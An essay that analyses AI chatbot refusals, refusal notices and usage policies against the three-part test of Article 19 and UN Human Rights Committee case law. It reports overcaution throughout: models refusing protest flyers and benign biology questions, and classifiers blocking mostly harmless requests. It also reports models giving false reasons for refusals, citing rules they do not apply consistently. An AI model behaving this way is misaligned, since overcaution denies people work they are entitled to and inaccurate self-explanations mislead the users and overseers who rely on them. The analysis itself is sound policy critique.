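A notice is useful only if it is true. When the Oversight Board asked for a protest flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, Claude Sonnet 4 refused on the grounds that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer requested against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro gave a similar reason for refusing some flyers against Xi Jinping, but wrote the ones against Trump and Erdogan. In another reply, to a user in Australia, it cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king. The Board found no sign that the general rules existed, which supports its warning not to rely on the reasons models give.

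*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models' accurate self-reports appeared much later in training than the behaviour they described. A model could therefore refuse something consistently and still be wrong about why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that models' explanations may simply follow the way people explain themselves in the training text. For example, "I don't criticise political leaders" is what a cautious press officer would say, so it would sound plausible even if it were not the real reason for the refusal.

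Asking a model again why it refused doesn't necessarily help. When El Touny pressed Copilot, it gave a fuller reason than "blocked content", but that reason may have been no more accurate.

Models also rarely mention rules when they refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as that the request was harmful or illegal, 23% gave no reason and only 6% cited a policy. An ethical judgement, such as that a protest flyer is irresponsible, is hard to appeal against because the user can't look it up the way they could look up a company's rule about flyers.

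Developers can avoid much of this by not relying on the model to explain itself. When a classifier blocks something, ordinary software can record which classifier it was, and Anthropic tells programmers to identify it by the category. No such record exists when the model refuses because of its training. The developer could instead make the model choose a rule from a published list as its reason, then test whether it follows that rule. Changing the name on the flyer, for example, would have shown within minutes that the model wasn't following its supposed rule about world leaders.

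If no rule fits, the notice should say that the model declined and that the developer doesn't know why. That would be embarrassing but true, and the developer could then treat the refusal as an error to fix. Researchers may eventually train models to explain their decisions accurately. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that people could then use the explanations to contest decisions, but recommends first checking that the explanations match what the model does.

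### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch. It says the classifier has a safety margin, meaning that it blocks some very likely harmless requests to catch similar dangerous ones. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said all the safeguards together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average hides large differences between subjects. In a small test in June, seconds0 put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every question on high-school biology, 73% of those on virology, and none on mathematics or philosophy. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. A biology teacher could hardly have used a model that a programmer might have used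 for a week without seeing a block. Developers should therefore publish refusal counts by topic, as SpeechMap proposes. They should also publish separate counts for each version of the model and each change to its filters, such as the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier.

Even a good classifier can block mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests (950) and 1% of the harmless ones (9,990). Fewer than 9% of the 10,940 blocked requests are harmful.

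The table shows what happens if the classifier still catches 950 harmful requests but flags fewer harmless ones.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Wrong blocks | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,949 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1,050 | about 90% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely increases the share of blocks that are correct. If the classifier caught all 1,000 and still flagged 1% of the other requests, that share would be only 9.1%.

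The actual error rate may also be higher than 1%. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 classifiers, and one of the better ones, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, only about 1% of the blocks in the example would be correct. Benchmark prompts aren't typical of what people ask, though, so the classifier might do much better or worse in ordinary use.

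A filter with this many false alarms can still be worth using. Inconveniencing 9,990 people would be justified if the 950 harmful requests were serious attempts to design a pathogen, but probably not if they were requests for spam. Reducing false alarms also usually means missing more harmful requests. Suppose a developer narrowed the filter so that its false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and it caught only 80% of the harmful requests. The filter would block about 9,000 fewer harmless users, but 200 harmful requests would get through instead of 50. That change would be worthwhile for spam but far too dangerous for pathogens, so a developer shouldn't use the same threshold for both.

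In the first row of the table, more than nine in ten of the people who see the notice have done nothing wrong. The notice therefore shouldn't lecture them about ethics, and it should make clear that the filter is often mistaken.

### What can replace a judge

Brennan insisted on a judge because he did not trust a censor to be sensitive enough to free expression. A developer can't provide a judge for every refusal. The 10,940 blocks in the example came from only a million requests, and reviewing each block for five minutes would take a person more than 900 hours.

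Sampling takes far less work. One reviewer could check 400 randomly chosen blocks in about a week and estimate the share that were correct to within roughly three percentage points. The reviewer should not work for the team that built the filter, and ideally not for the company. A random sample is also better evidence than a count of successful appeals, because people who appeal may be unusually persistent or unusually sure they were right.

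Checking a sample of blocked requests won't reveal the harmful ones that got through. In the example, 50 of the 989,060 unblocked requests are harmful, or about one in 20,000, so a random check of a few hundred would almost certainly find none. The developer has to send the filter harmful test requests and count how many it misses.

Reviewers also need records, and keeping them affects everyone's privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to help find wrongly blocked requests, and says it logs all human access to the data. A developer could keep less data by storing only a random sample of blocked requests, plus any that users ask it to review.

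Outsiders can check some things without seeing anyone's conversations. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. More usefully, the system detected changes that no company had announced. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues noticed that both changes coincided with political events, but could not tell what had caused them. Repeating an encyclopedia is also an unusual request, so these figures don't show how often real users meet a refusal, which only the developer can count.

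Commercial pressure will correct some errors without any auditor. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Programmers spend a lot of money on models and complain loudly, but hardly anyone asks for a flyer against the King of Cambodia, so a developer could get that request wrong for years without losing a customer. Auditors should spend more time on subjects like this, where commercial pressure is unlikely to correct errors.

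Sampling and audits improve the filter, but they don't help a student whose homework question it has already blocked. Developers should reserve individual human review for people who ask for it after a second automatic check, and for cases where a mistake has serious consequences, such as repeated blocks that stop someone from working.

### Explaining a block to someone who means harm

Anthropic said it hid its restriction on AI development because a hidden safeguard can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. A visible one has to be robust, the company explained, because people can probe it. Willison (2026) reproduces this part of the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. In the rest, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company warned that making the restriction visible would mean more false positives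 for harmless users until the classifiers improved. Anthropic still concluded that hiding the restriction had been the wrong choice.

A more detailed explanation gives an attacker more help. Someone who asks for malware learns almost nothing from a notice that gives only the category, "cyber". If the notice gave the exact phrase that set off the filter, or a score for how suspicious the request looked, they could write a program to reword the request until it passed. Developers can therefore tell everyone the category and the rule, and show the finer detail only to a reviewer. When an uploaded file caused the block, developers can name the file without identifying the sentence responsible.

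The case for secretly giving a weakened answer instead of refusing is strongest in biology. A hacker can run a weakened exploit and see at once that it fails, but someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might waste months on bad instructions. A vaccine researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake might waste months too, but would have lost only a few minutes to an open refusal. With the 1% error rate in the example, the developer would mislead more than ten harmless people for every harmful one.

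## Checking a written policy against the three-part test of Article 19

A notice that names the rule behind a refusal helps the user only if the rule is clear and justified. The three-part test in Article 19(3) of the Covenant is a way to check both. A state may restrict expression only if the restriction is "provided by law", serves one of the aims listed in the treaty, and is "necessary" for that aim.

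In General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee puts the burden of proof on the state, which has to identify the law it relied on, show exactly what the threat was, and explain why it needed this particular measure. The Committee then judges the case for itself, without the latitude that European judges often allow governments.

### English signs in Quebec

In July 1988 Quebec's language authority told Gordon McIntyre, an undertaker, that his sign reading "Kelly Funeral Home" broke the law because it was not in French. He took it down, although more than a third of the town spoke English. That December Canada's Supreme Court struck down the province's French-only rules. A week later Quebec passed a new ban on outdoor signs in other languages, using a constitutional clause that let it override the judgment.

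McIntyre complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, as did the painter John Ballantyne and a designer. The Committee's decision, *Communications Nos. 359/1989 and 385/1989* (1993), is usually called *Ballantyne v. Canada*. It applies the three parts of the test in order.

Quebec passed the first part easily, since the ban was in a published statute. On the second part, the Committee considered whether the ban protected the rights of others, which could only mean the right of French-speaking Canadians to use their own language. It found that an English sign did not threaten that right or public order. On the third part, it accepted that French speakers were in a vulnerable position in Canada but thought Quebec could protect them without banning English, for example by requiring signs in both languages.

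Quebec had argued that the language people see on the street influences the language they use, and that French needed help on a continent dominated by English. One Committee member, Birame Ndiaye, found this persuasive and dissented. Ndiaye thought Quebec's aim was legitimate because the Covenant protects minority languages so that the minority itself survives. That is a serious argument for the aim, but it doesn't show that bilingual signs would have been insufficient.

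A developer that publishes a clear ban on some subject has met the first part of the test, as Quebec did, but must still meet the other two. Applying the ban to everyone alike doesn't help much. The Committee found no discrimination in Quebec, because French speakers were also forbidden to advertise in English, but it still found a violation of Article 19. A model that refused to write about abortion for either side would be even-handed but could fail in the same way.

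### Reasons that arrive too late

On 23 March 1997 Vladimir Laptsevich was handing out leaflets in the Belarusian city of Mogilev to mark the anniversary of a declaration of independence. Police confiscated the 37 copies he had left, and the authorities fined him 390,000 roubles because the leaflets lacked publication details required by the press law. He had printed the number of copies, 200, on each leaflet to show that the law did not apply, since he understood it to cover print runs of 300 or more. Belarus replied that the exception for small runs did not extend to leaflets.

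The UN Human Rights Committee decided *Vladimir Petrovich Laptsevich v. Belarus* (2000) on necessity rather than on the clarity of the law. The Committee remarked that the law seemed to leave room for interpretation, but declined to second-guess the Belarusian courts' reading of it. Even if the law did apply, Belarus had to explain why someone with 200 leaflets needed registration numbers from the authorities, and why a fine was not enough without seizing the leaflets too, and it explained neither.

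Belarus told the Committee that the leaflets misrepresented history and called on people to emulate an armed struggle. The Committee disregarded this argument because nothing suggested that the police or the courts had acted on anything except the details missing from the leaflets. A developer should likewise defend a refusal only by the rule that the model or classifier actually applied. It should also justify each consequence separately, since a reason for blocking one answer may not justify keeping the rest of the conversation on a weaker model or suspending the account.

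Officials in Uzbekistan kept changing their reasons for stopping a newspaper. Rakhim Mavlonov edited *Oina*, the only independent Tajik-language newspaper in the Samarkand region, which had about 3,000 subscribers and went to dozens of schools. In March 2001 one of its two registered founders withdrew. The regional press department cancelled the paper's licence, told printers not to print it, and then refused to register it again. The officials said that *Oina* had stirred up ethnic hostility and insulted local officials, but they did not identify any article that had done so. The state censor who had approved every issue sat on the commission that refused the registration.

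When Mavlonov went to court, the press department added that the remaining founder's finances were unstable and that he had no journalism degree. One court relied instead on missing pages and a wrong surname in the application. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation in *Communication 1334/2004* (2009) because Uzbekistan had not connected any of its requirements to an aim listed in Article 19. The Committee did not decide whether a state may require newspapers to register.

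A regular reader of *Oina*, Shansiy Sa'di, had joined the complaint, and the Committee held that Uzbekistan had also violated Sa'di's right to receive information. Two members disagreed with that part, pointing out that this reasoning would let every reader or viewer of a suppressed publication bring a case. Their worry has less force when a chatbot refuses someone's request to summarise a report, because the model has refused that person directly. People who might have read the flyer about Xi Jinping if Claude had written it are much more like Sa'di.

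### A usage policy in place of a law

Companies can't pass laws, so anyone who applies the test to them has to decide what to accept in place of a law. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accepted a public usage policy, and a year later Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked for one that was also detailed. Such a policy is a sensible substitute, but it does only half of what a law is supposed to do.

A law has to guide the officials who enforce it as well as the people who must follow it. A usage policy can tell users what they may ask for, but the guidance for enforcing it in a model lies in the instructions the developer gives to the people who rate the model's answers, and in the definitions used for each classifier. An auditor should ask for these and compare them with what the company has published.

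Some evidence suggests that a model's refusals can differ from the company's written policy. In January 2024 Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama ran their 28 test prompts through OpenAI's tool for checking whether content complies with its usage policies. The tool flagged one prompt, but ChatGPT refused eight. The comparison is imperfect because the tool read only the prompts, and it might have flagged some of the posts that ChatGPT would have written. Still, ChatGPT could easily have refused a user whose request had passed the company's own check.

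Claude's refusal to write flyers against Xi fails at this first stage because nobody has found a published rule behind it. General Comment 34 also excludes restrictions based on traditional, religious or other customary law. A habit that a model learned from its training text resembles a custom, because nobody enacted it or can look up its limits.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that vague policies also leave developers more exposed to informal government pressure, because developers can't point to firm guidance on what their models may produce. When Missouri's attorney general objected to how chatbots had ranked presidents, a company with a published rule on political opinions could have cited it in response.

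### Brand protection and user comfort

A refusal that serves only to spare the developer bad press fails the test, because Article 19 allows restrictions only for the aims it lists. One of those aims is protecting the reputations of others, but the UN Human Rights Committee reads "others" to mean other people, individually or as members of a community.

The motives for a refusal are often mixed. When a model declines to invent a sexual allegation against a senator, it protects the senator's reputation and also saves the developer from a scandal. The refusal still has a legitimate aim even though the developer benefits. One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether the company would keep the rule if journalists could never find out about the answers. It would keep a rule against falsely accusing people of crimes, but it might drop a rule against jokes about its chief executive.

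A developer cannot justify refusing ordinary political attacks on a ruler by saying that it is protecting the ruler's reputation. General Comment 34 treats heads of state as legitimate targets of criticism and opposition, and an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty.

User comfort is not on the list either, and Article 19 covers even deeply offensive expression. An adult who asks for an offensive limerick also hardly seems to need protection from it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama suggest letting users choose what content they see. A developer doesn't have to justify keeping swearing out of someone's stories if that person turned on the setting. Public morals are on the list, but General Comment 34 requires a restriction on moral grounds to rest on principles that don't come exclusively from one tradition. A developer would therefore struggle to base a worldwide refusal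 of erotic fiction on the standards of its home country.

A company is free to refuse some requests for purely commercial reasons. Listing these refusals as commercial choices that fail the test is more honest than describing them as safety measures, and an auditor may well decide that a few of them don't matter much.

### What developers had written

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the policies of six chatbots on 8 January 2024. They found that none of the six clearly defined misinformation or explained the harm that justified banning it. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, banned "content that may spread misinformation", and Google banned content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead".

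Cohere did attempt a definition, which included "harmful false claims about government policies, or public figures". This may have been worse than no definition, because it gave special protection to the subjects on which people most need to be able to contradict officials. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama feared that such a rule could enforce the official version of events. They cited China, where by February 2020 the authorities had opened 5,511 criminal investigations into people who shared information about the COVID-19 outbreak, accusing them of spreading falsehoods.

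The definitions had improved by the time Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected eight developers' policies in May and June 2025. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek at least partly explained what they meant by disinformation, while OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba did not. xAI had no disinformation rule and only asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of the model's output. None of the other seven fully explained what harm its rule was meant to prevent, though a few mentioned health or elections.

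Anthropic's definition was the most detailed. Besides impersonation, it covered "conspiratorial narratives meant to target a specific group, individual or entity" and "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". This gives users some idea of what is prohibited, but the item on science has no limit. Read literally, it would forbid a teacher from asking for three wrong answers to a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis.

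Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI full marks on necessity, which seems generous. The companies' policies contained no analysis of whether the restrictions were needed. They got the marks for system cards and public statements about reducing refusals, but refusing less often doesn't show that the remaining refusals are necessary.

The scoring also produces an odd result for xAI, which ranked first for its terms and policies with 11 points out of 16. Having few written restrictions helps users if the model also refuses very little, as Grok 4 did in the same project's tests. But a developer could get a similar score by deleting its rules without changing the model's training. Users would then get the same refusals with no way to predict them.

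OpenAI has since made at least one of its rules more precise. In a copy from November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited using its services "to manipulate or deceive people", and listed uses such as fraud, impersonation and political campaigning. A newer help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and gives examples of what is and isn't allowed.

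Someone who wants help with a leaflet can now better tell whether the rule allows it, although the word "scaled" doesn't tell them whether 200 copies would be too many. The rule is harder to justify as necessary. General Comment 34 allows states to protect voters from intimidation, but it lists limits on the number and type of campaign materials among the restrictions that have worried the Committee. OpenAI's definition covers truthful messages as well as deceptive ones, so the company would need to explain why a rule against deception and intimidation is not enough.

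### Less restrictive than refusing

General Comment 34 requires a restriction to be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its purpose. A state that wants to protect the public usually has several options short of a ban. Similarly, a developer can usually have the model answer part of a request, or answer all of it and add context, instead of refusing.

Added context works much like the bilingual signs that the UN Human Rights Committee suggested to Quebec, because the speaker's own words stay and other text appears beside them. The added text can, however, outweigh the original. In the 2024 tests, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked Pi for the arguments that people make against letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments. Pi's reply had 55 words on the arguments and 92 on why they were wrong. The researchers fairly counted this as an answer, but most of it was rebuttal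 that the user hadn't asked for. Quebec's sign rules also came to favor the added text. In a later case, the Committee describes newer provisions based on the "marked predominance" of French.

Where a model puts context also matters. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues distinguish between asking whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory and asking for a social media post arguing that it did. When asked the question, a model can reasonably give the most reliable information it has, including the evidence on each side. The post is the user's speech, so if the model thinks the argument is weak, it should say so outside the draft, where the user can read the warning without having to publish it.

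OpenAI introduced a more systematic way of giving partial answers, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier safety training mostly taught a model to either comply or refuse based on the request. Safe-completion training focuses on the model's answer instead, and teaches the model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If a user asks how a nerve agent works, for example, the model could explain what it does to the body and how doctors treat exposure, but leave out how to make it. The order against the hydrogen bomb article divided the material in much the same way.

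The reported results are encouraging but limited. Meta says that Llama 4 refuses fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. If the newer model has caused no more harm on those topics, which Meta is well placed to check, most of the earlier refusals were unnecessary. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often answered ambiguous requests with general information where its predecessor would have refused. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite what OpenAI's safe completions are designed to do but give no measured effect. GPT-5 still declined about a third of their requests for Facebook posts, so the method had not eliminated refusals of ordinary political writing requests.

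A partial answer needs a notice as much as a refusal does, because someone who gets four of the six steps in a laboratory procedure may think they have all six.

### Rewriting a ban on misinformation

Inflection's old clause against "content that may spread misinformation" is a good one to practise on, because nearly every word causes a problem.

"Content" includes everything a model can write, so the clause covers a novel with a lying narrator and a newspaper's list of common myths. "May" sets no minimum probability, whereas General Comment 34 requires a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. "Spread" doesn't fit a chatbot's answer well, because the answer goes to one person, who then decides whether to publish it. "Misinformation" is undefined and usually includes honest mistakes. The Covenant does not permit a general ban on mistaken opinions, and the clause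 isn't limited to any specific harm.

A first revision might read, "The model will not write false information about elections." The subject is now clear, but people disagree about what is false, and a model following this rule might refuse to help someone argue that an election was unfair. The rule still doesn't state its aim, so nobody can tell whether such a refusal serves that aim.

A second attempt might read: "To protect the right to vote, the model will not write messages that give a false date, place or method of voting." This is much better because users can understand it, and General Comment 34 mentions the right to vote as something a restriction may protect. The link to the harm is direct, since a voter who turns up a day late can't vote. But the rule is still too broad to pass the necessity test. It would block a fake message that a teacher wanted for a lesson on spotting fraud,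 and a message from a volunteer who had got the date wrong by mistake.

The third version deals with those cases:

> To protect the right to vote, the model will not write a message that gives a false date, place or method of voting in a public election and is meant to make voters believe it. The model will check these details against the election authority's published notice. If the user seems to have made a mistake, the model will correct it and write the message. This rule does not cover fiction, teaching, research, opinions about an election, or reports of problems at polling stations. When the model applies this rule, it will tell the user.

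The exception for reports of problems exists because the official notice may be out of date. A resident who writes that the local polling station has closed early could be right while the notice is wrong, and the rule shouldn't make the election authority the judge of that. The exceptions depend on what the user is writing, not who they are. A model can't check a press card, and General Comment 34 treats journalism as an activity shared by professionals, bloggers and other self-publishers.

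The table compares what the two rules allow.

| Request | Original clause | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| A post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory | Could be refused | Allowed |
| An essay arguing that the last election was unfair | Could be refused | Allowed |
| A list of vaccine myths for a fact-checking article | Could be refused | Allowed |
| A story in which a villain sends voters the wrong date | Could be refused | Allowed |
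| A reminder to vote that has the wrong date by mistake | Could be refused | Allowed, with the date corrected |
| A text telling a rival party's supporters to vote a day late | Refused | Refused |
| A post recommending bleach as a cure for an infection | Refused | Not covered |

The rewritten rule meets the requirements of clarity and legitimate aim. It is weakest on effectiveness, because anyone can type the wrong election date into a message without help. It probably does more to hinder someone who wants the same lie in twelve languages, with a different polling station for each neighbourhood. The developer should drop the rule if, after two major elections, it has stopped only legitimate users such as teachers and novelists.

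The bleach post needs its own rule, with public health as its aim. This rule is harder to write because no official notice settles medical questions and health agencies sometimes change their advice. The developer could limit it to false claims that would probably kill or seriously injure someone who acted on them. The model would then refuse to recommend bleach but still help a user argue about where a virus came from or whether a government closed schools for too long.

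Dishonest people will look for gaps in rules this narrow. A vague clause lets a developer respond to a new kind of fraud on the day it appears, whereas a precise one may need rewriting first. But a company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, far faster than a parliament can usually change a law. It could publish a temporary rule with a reason and an expiry date, then either justify the rule properly or let it lapse.

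## Using Article 19 decisions on disputed kinds of speech

A developer writing narrow rules can draw on past decisions by the UN Human Rights Committee, which has ruled on a journalist who insulted a president, a teacher who published attacks on Jews and a professor who denied the Holocaust. The Committee's General Comment 34 also briefly covers blasphemy, libel and state secrets. The three men had already published their views, and they lost their liberty, a teaching post or money as a result. A model's refusal is milder and comes before publication, so the decisions need some adjustment before they fit a model.

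### Criticism of rulers

In 1999 the Angolan journalist Rafael Marques de Morais wrote several newspaper articles attacking President José Eduardo dos Santos, whom he held responsible for "the destruction of the country" and for promoting corruption. Twenty police officers arrested him at home at gunpoint. The authorities held him for forty days, the first ten without contact with his lawyer or family, and charged him only on the day they released him.

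At his trial Marques offered government resolutions and speeches by the president as evidence that his accusations were true. The court refused to consider them, because Angola's press law did not let anyone prove the truth of a statement that defamed the president. It sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine. Angola's Supreme Court suspended the prison term but upheld a conviction for insulting the president, citing "the respect that is due to the organs of sovereignty".

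The UN Human Rights Committee found in *Rafael Marques de Morais v. Angola* (2005) that Angola had violated Article 19. It was willing to assume that Angola's actions were lawful under Angolan law and had a legitimate aim, such as protecting the president's reputation. But it found the punishment disproportionate because a president, as a public figure, has to put up with criticism, and it held that the ban on proving the truth made the violation worse. Angola never answered the complaint and, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Angola Must Comply with United Nations Freedom of Expression Ruling* (2005), also let the Committee's 90-day deadline pass.

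A developer could fairly reply that the UN Human Rights Committee objected to the severity of the punishment, and that refusing to write a flyer is far milder than six months in prison. But General Comment 34 is broader. In it, the Committee expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch, and about laws against disrespect for authority, flags and symbols. The Committee also says that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army, and that they may not stop a website from publishing something solely because it criticises the government. The rule about websites applies however mild the measure is.

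The Committee objects to laws like the Thai ones that Gemini 3 Pro cited when it refused a request for a flyer against the king. In another of the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Opus 4 gave a more appealing reason, that protest material could "put individuals at risk". A protester in Bangkok could indeed go to prison for a flyer. But Article 19 allows restrictions that protect the rights of others, and here the person in danger is usually the one asking, rather than someone else. A warning about the law restricts that person less than a refusal and lets them weigh the risk themselves.

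For violent slogans, the Oversight Board's decisions are more useful than the Committee's. The Board thought Meta should allow a protest slogan about Iran's Ali Khamenei, because people often use it as political rhetoric meaning "down with Khamenei". It also protected a post that figuratively expressed dislike of Japan's prime minister. In other cases, including one about Cambodia's prime minister, it found that companies should remove posts that incite violence. A model asked to translate protest chants should therefore consider whether anyone would take the words as an instruction. If it read them literally, it would refuse many ordinary chants.

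### Hatred

Article 20(2) of the Covenant requires states to ban "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites people to discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 19 only permits such a ban, and a state that adopts one under Article 20 must still show that the ban passes Article 19's three-part test. American law is close to the opposite, since the First Amendment protects hateful viewpoints.

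Malcolm Ross taught remedial reading in New Brunswick, Canada. In his own time he wrote books and pamphlets alleging that Jewish leaders were prominent in an international conspiracy against Christianity. Nobody showed that he had brought these views into class. In 1988 David Attis, a Jewish father whose children went to another school in the district, complained that the school board had condoned Ross's views. Two students said others had carved swastikas into Jewish children's desks and drawn them on blackboards. A board of inquiry found no direct evidence that Ross had caused any of this, but thought it reasonable to expect that his writings had influenced some of it. It ordered the school board to move him out of teaching, and to dismiss him if he published anything more about a Jewish conspiracy.

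Canada's Supreme Court upheld the transfer but found the threat of dismissal unjustified, because that part of the order amounted to a permanent ban on expressing his views.

Ross then took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee and lost (*Malcolm Ross v. Canada*, 2000). Canada had argued that it hadn't restricted his expression, since he could still publish while working in another job. The Committee rejected that argument, saying that losing a teaching post because of one's opinions is a restriction even if it costs little or no money. But it held that the restriction was justified, because teachers have a lot of influence over children and Jewish pupils had a right to schooling free from prejudice.

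Developers who point out that a refused user can go elsewhere make much the same argument as Canada did. On the Committee's reasoning, a measure still restricts expression even if the speaker has other outlets, although the mildness of Canada's measure helped its case.

The decision supports strict rules for a model that a school district gives to twelve-year-olds, who may assume that the school approves of whatever the model writes. It gives much less support for refusing to draft an adult's pamphlet, because the Canadian judges rejected the one part of the order that would have taken away Ross's freedom to publish.

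Courts also need a test for hateful speech outside schools, and experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, proposed one in October 2012. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) published their Rabat Plan of Action in its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013). The plan, which is not a treaty, asks courts to examine six factors before treating speech as a crime: context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. Carelessness and merely passing material on don't count as intent.

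The experts also distinguished three kinds of speech: speech that deserves a criminal penalty, speech that might justify a civil suit or an administrative sanction, and speech that is intolerant or uncivil but that the law should leave alone. A developer doesn't need proof of a crime before its model declines a request, because a refusal is not a penalty. But a rule against "hateful content" that covered everything intolerant or uncivil would block much of what people say about immigration, religion and each other's politics.

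### Denial of historical crimes

In July 1990 France passed the Gayssot Act, which made it an offence to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Nuremberg tribunal had tried Nazi leaders. Two months later a magazine published an interview in which Robert Faurisson, a French literature professor, called the Nazi gas chambers a myth and a dishonest fabrication. A Paris court convicted him and the magazine's editor.

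Faurisson's complaint failed too. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996), the members declined to judge the Act as a whole and accepted that other prosecutions under it might breach the Covenant. They found that his statements were likely to strengthen antisemitism, and that Jews in France had a right to live without fear of it. They gave thin reasons for finding a criminal conviction necessary. They relied mainly on a French minister's description of Holocaust denial as the principal vehicle for antisemitism, because they had seen no argument that undermined it.

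Several members gave better reasons in separate opinions. Elizabeth Evatt and David Kretzmer thought the Act far too broad, since it seemed to forbid honest research and took no account of the author's intention. They still accepted the conviction because Faurisson had implied that Jews, the victims, had made the story up for their own purposes. Prafullachandra Bhagwati wrote that a law against merely denying a historical event would clearly be inconsistent with Article 19.

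Fifteen years later, the UN Human Rights Committee said in paragraph 49 of General Comment 34 that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. The footnote to that sentence cites Faurisson's case, even though France won it. The two positions conflict if the case is read as approving a general ban on Holocaust denial. They fit together reasonably well on Evatt and Kretzmer's reading, because paragraph 49 still allows restrictions on expression that Article 19 permits or Article 20 requires.

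On that reading, a model can refuse to write a leaflet claiming that Jews made up the gas chambers, but it shouldn't refuse a student asking what deniers argue and why historians reject it, or a historian correcting the record. Faurisson correctly pointed out that the Nuremberg indictment had blamed the Germans for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn, which the Soviets had committed. A rule against contesting anything alleged at Nuremberg would have barred people from challenging that Soviet lie.

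A post that flatly denies a massacre without accusing anyone of inventing it is a harder case. Under paragraph 49, a state could not ban it merely for being wrong. The developer can have the model say plainly, outside the draft, that the massacre happened. It is less clear whether the model should also write the draft, because a denial often implies that the survivors are lying even when the text never mentions them. A developer that refuses all such requests also has to say which massacres its rule covers, and some governments would want to influence that choice.

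### Blasphemy and false accusations

The Committee's guidance on blasphemy is much clearer. General Comment 34 states that laws against showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the Covenant, unless the disrespect amounts to incitement under Article 20. Even then, a state may not favour one religion over another, favour believers over non-believers, or punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on doctrine. The Rabat experts urged states to repeal their blasphemy laws, citing many examples of persecution of religious minorities and atheists. OHCHR records their view that freedom of religion does not include a right to a religion free from ridicule.

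A model following this guidance would write a sketch mocking a miracle from any religion, but could refuse to call the people who believe in it vermin. Criticism of a religion is sometimes harder to distinguish from an attack on its followers. Ross's lawyer described his client's writings as religious opinions opposed to Judaism, while the board of inquiry found that they urged Christians to hold Jews in contempt. The model therefore has to check whom the text attacks and not rely on the user's description of it.

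Accusing someone of blasphemy can be more dangerous than committing it. The Oversight Board lists a case about a Pakistani political candidate accused of blasphemy among those where it found that companies should remove content that incites violence. There is more reason for a model to refuse to help a user denounce a neighbour as a blasphemer than to refuse to write jokes about a prophet.

The Committee's advice to states about defamation is useful for dealing with false accusations. Truth should be a defence, and the law should not apply to statements that nobody can verify. States should consider not penalising people who publish something untrue about a public figure by mistake and without malice. They should also recognise a defence for people who criticise someone on a subject of public interest.

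If a user wants a post calling a minister a disgrace, the model can write it, since nobody can prove or disprove that. If the post says the minister took a bribe, the model should look at the user's evidence, as the Angolan court refused to do for Marques. The model can write the accusation if the user has a court record to cite, but if the user has only a suspicious contract, it can write that the contract needs investigating. The Committee tolerates honest mistakes, but that doesn't excuse a model that invents the bribe, because the user may then publish the invention in good faith.

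### Dangerous instructions

None of these decisions concerns instructions for making a weapon, so a developer has to reason from the aims for which Article 19 allows restrictions on speech. Restricting a method for spreading a lethal virus plainly protects national security, public order, public health and the rights of the people the virus would kill. The link to the harm is also more direct than with hateful speech, because a working laboratory procedure helps a person who has already decided to kill, while a pamphlet has to persuade someone before it does damage.

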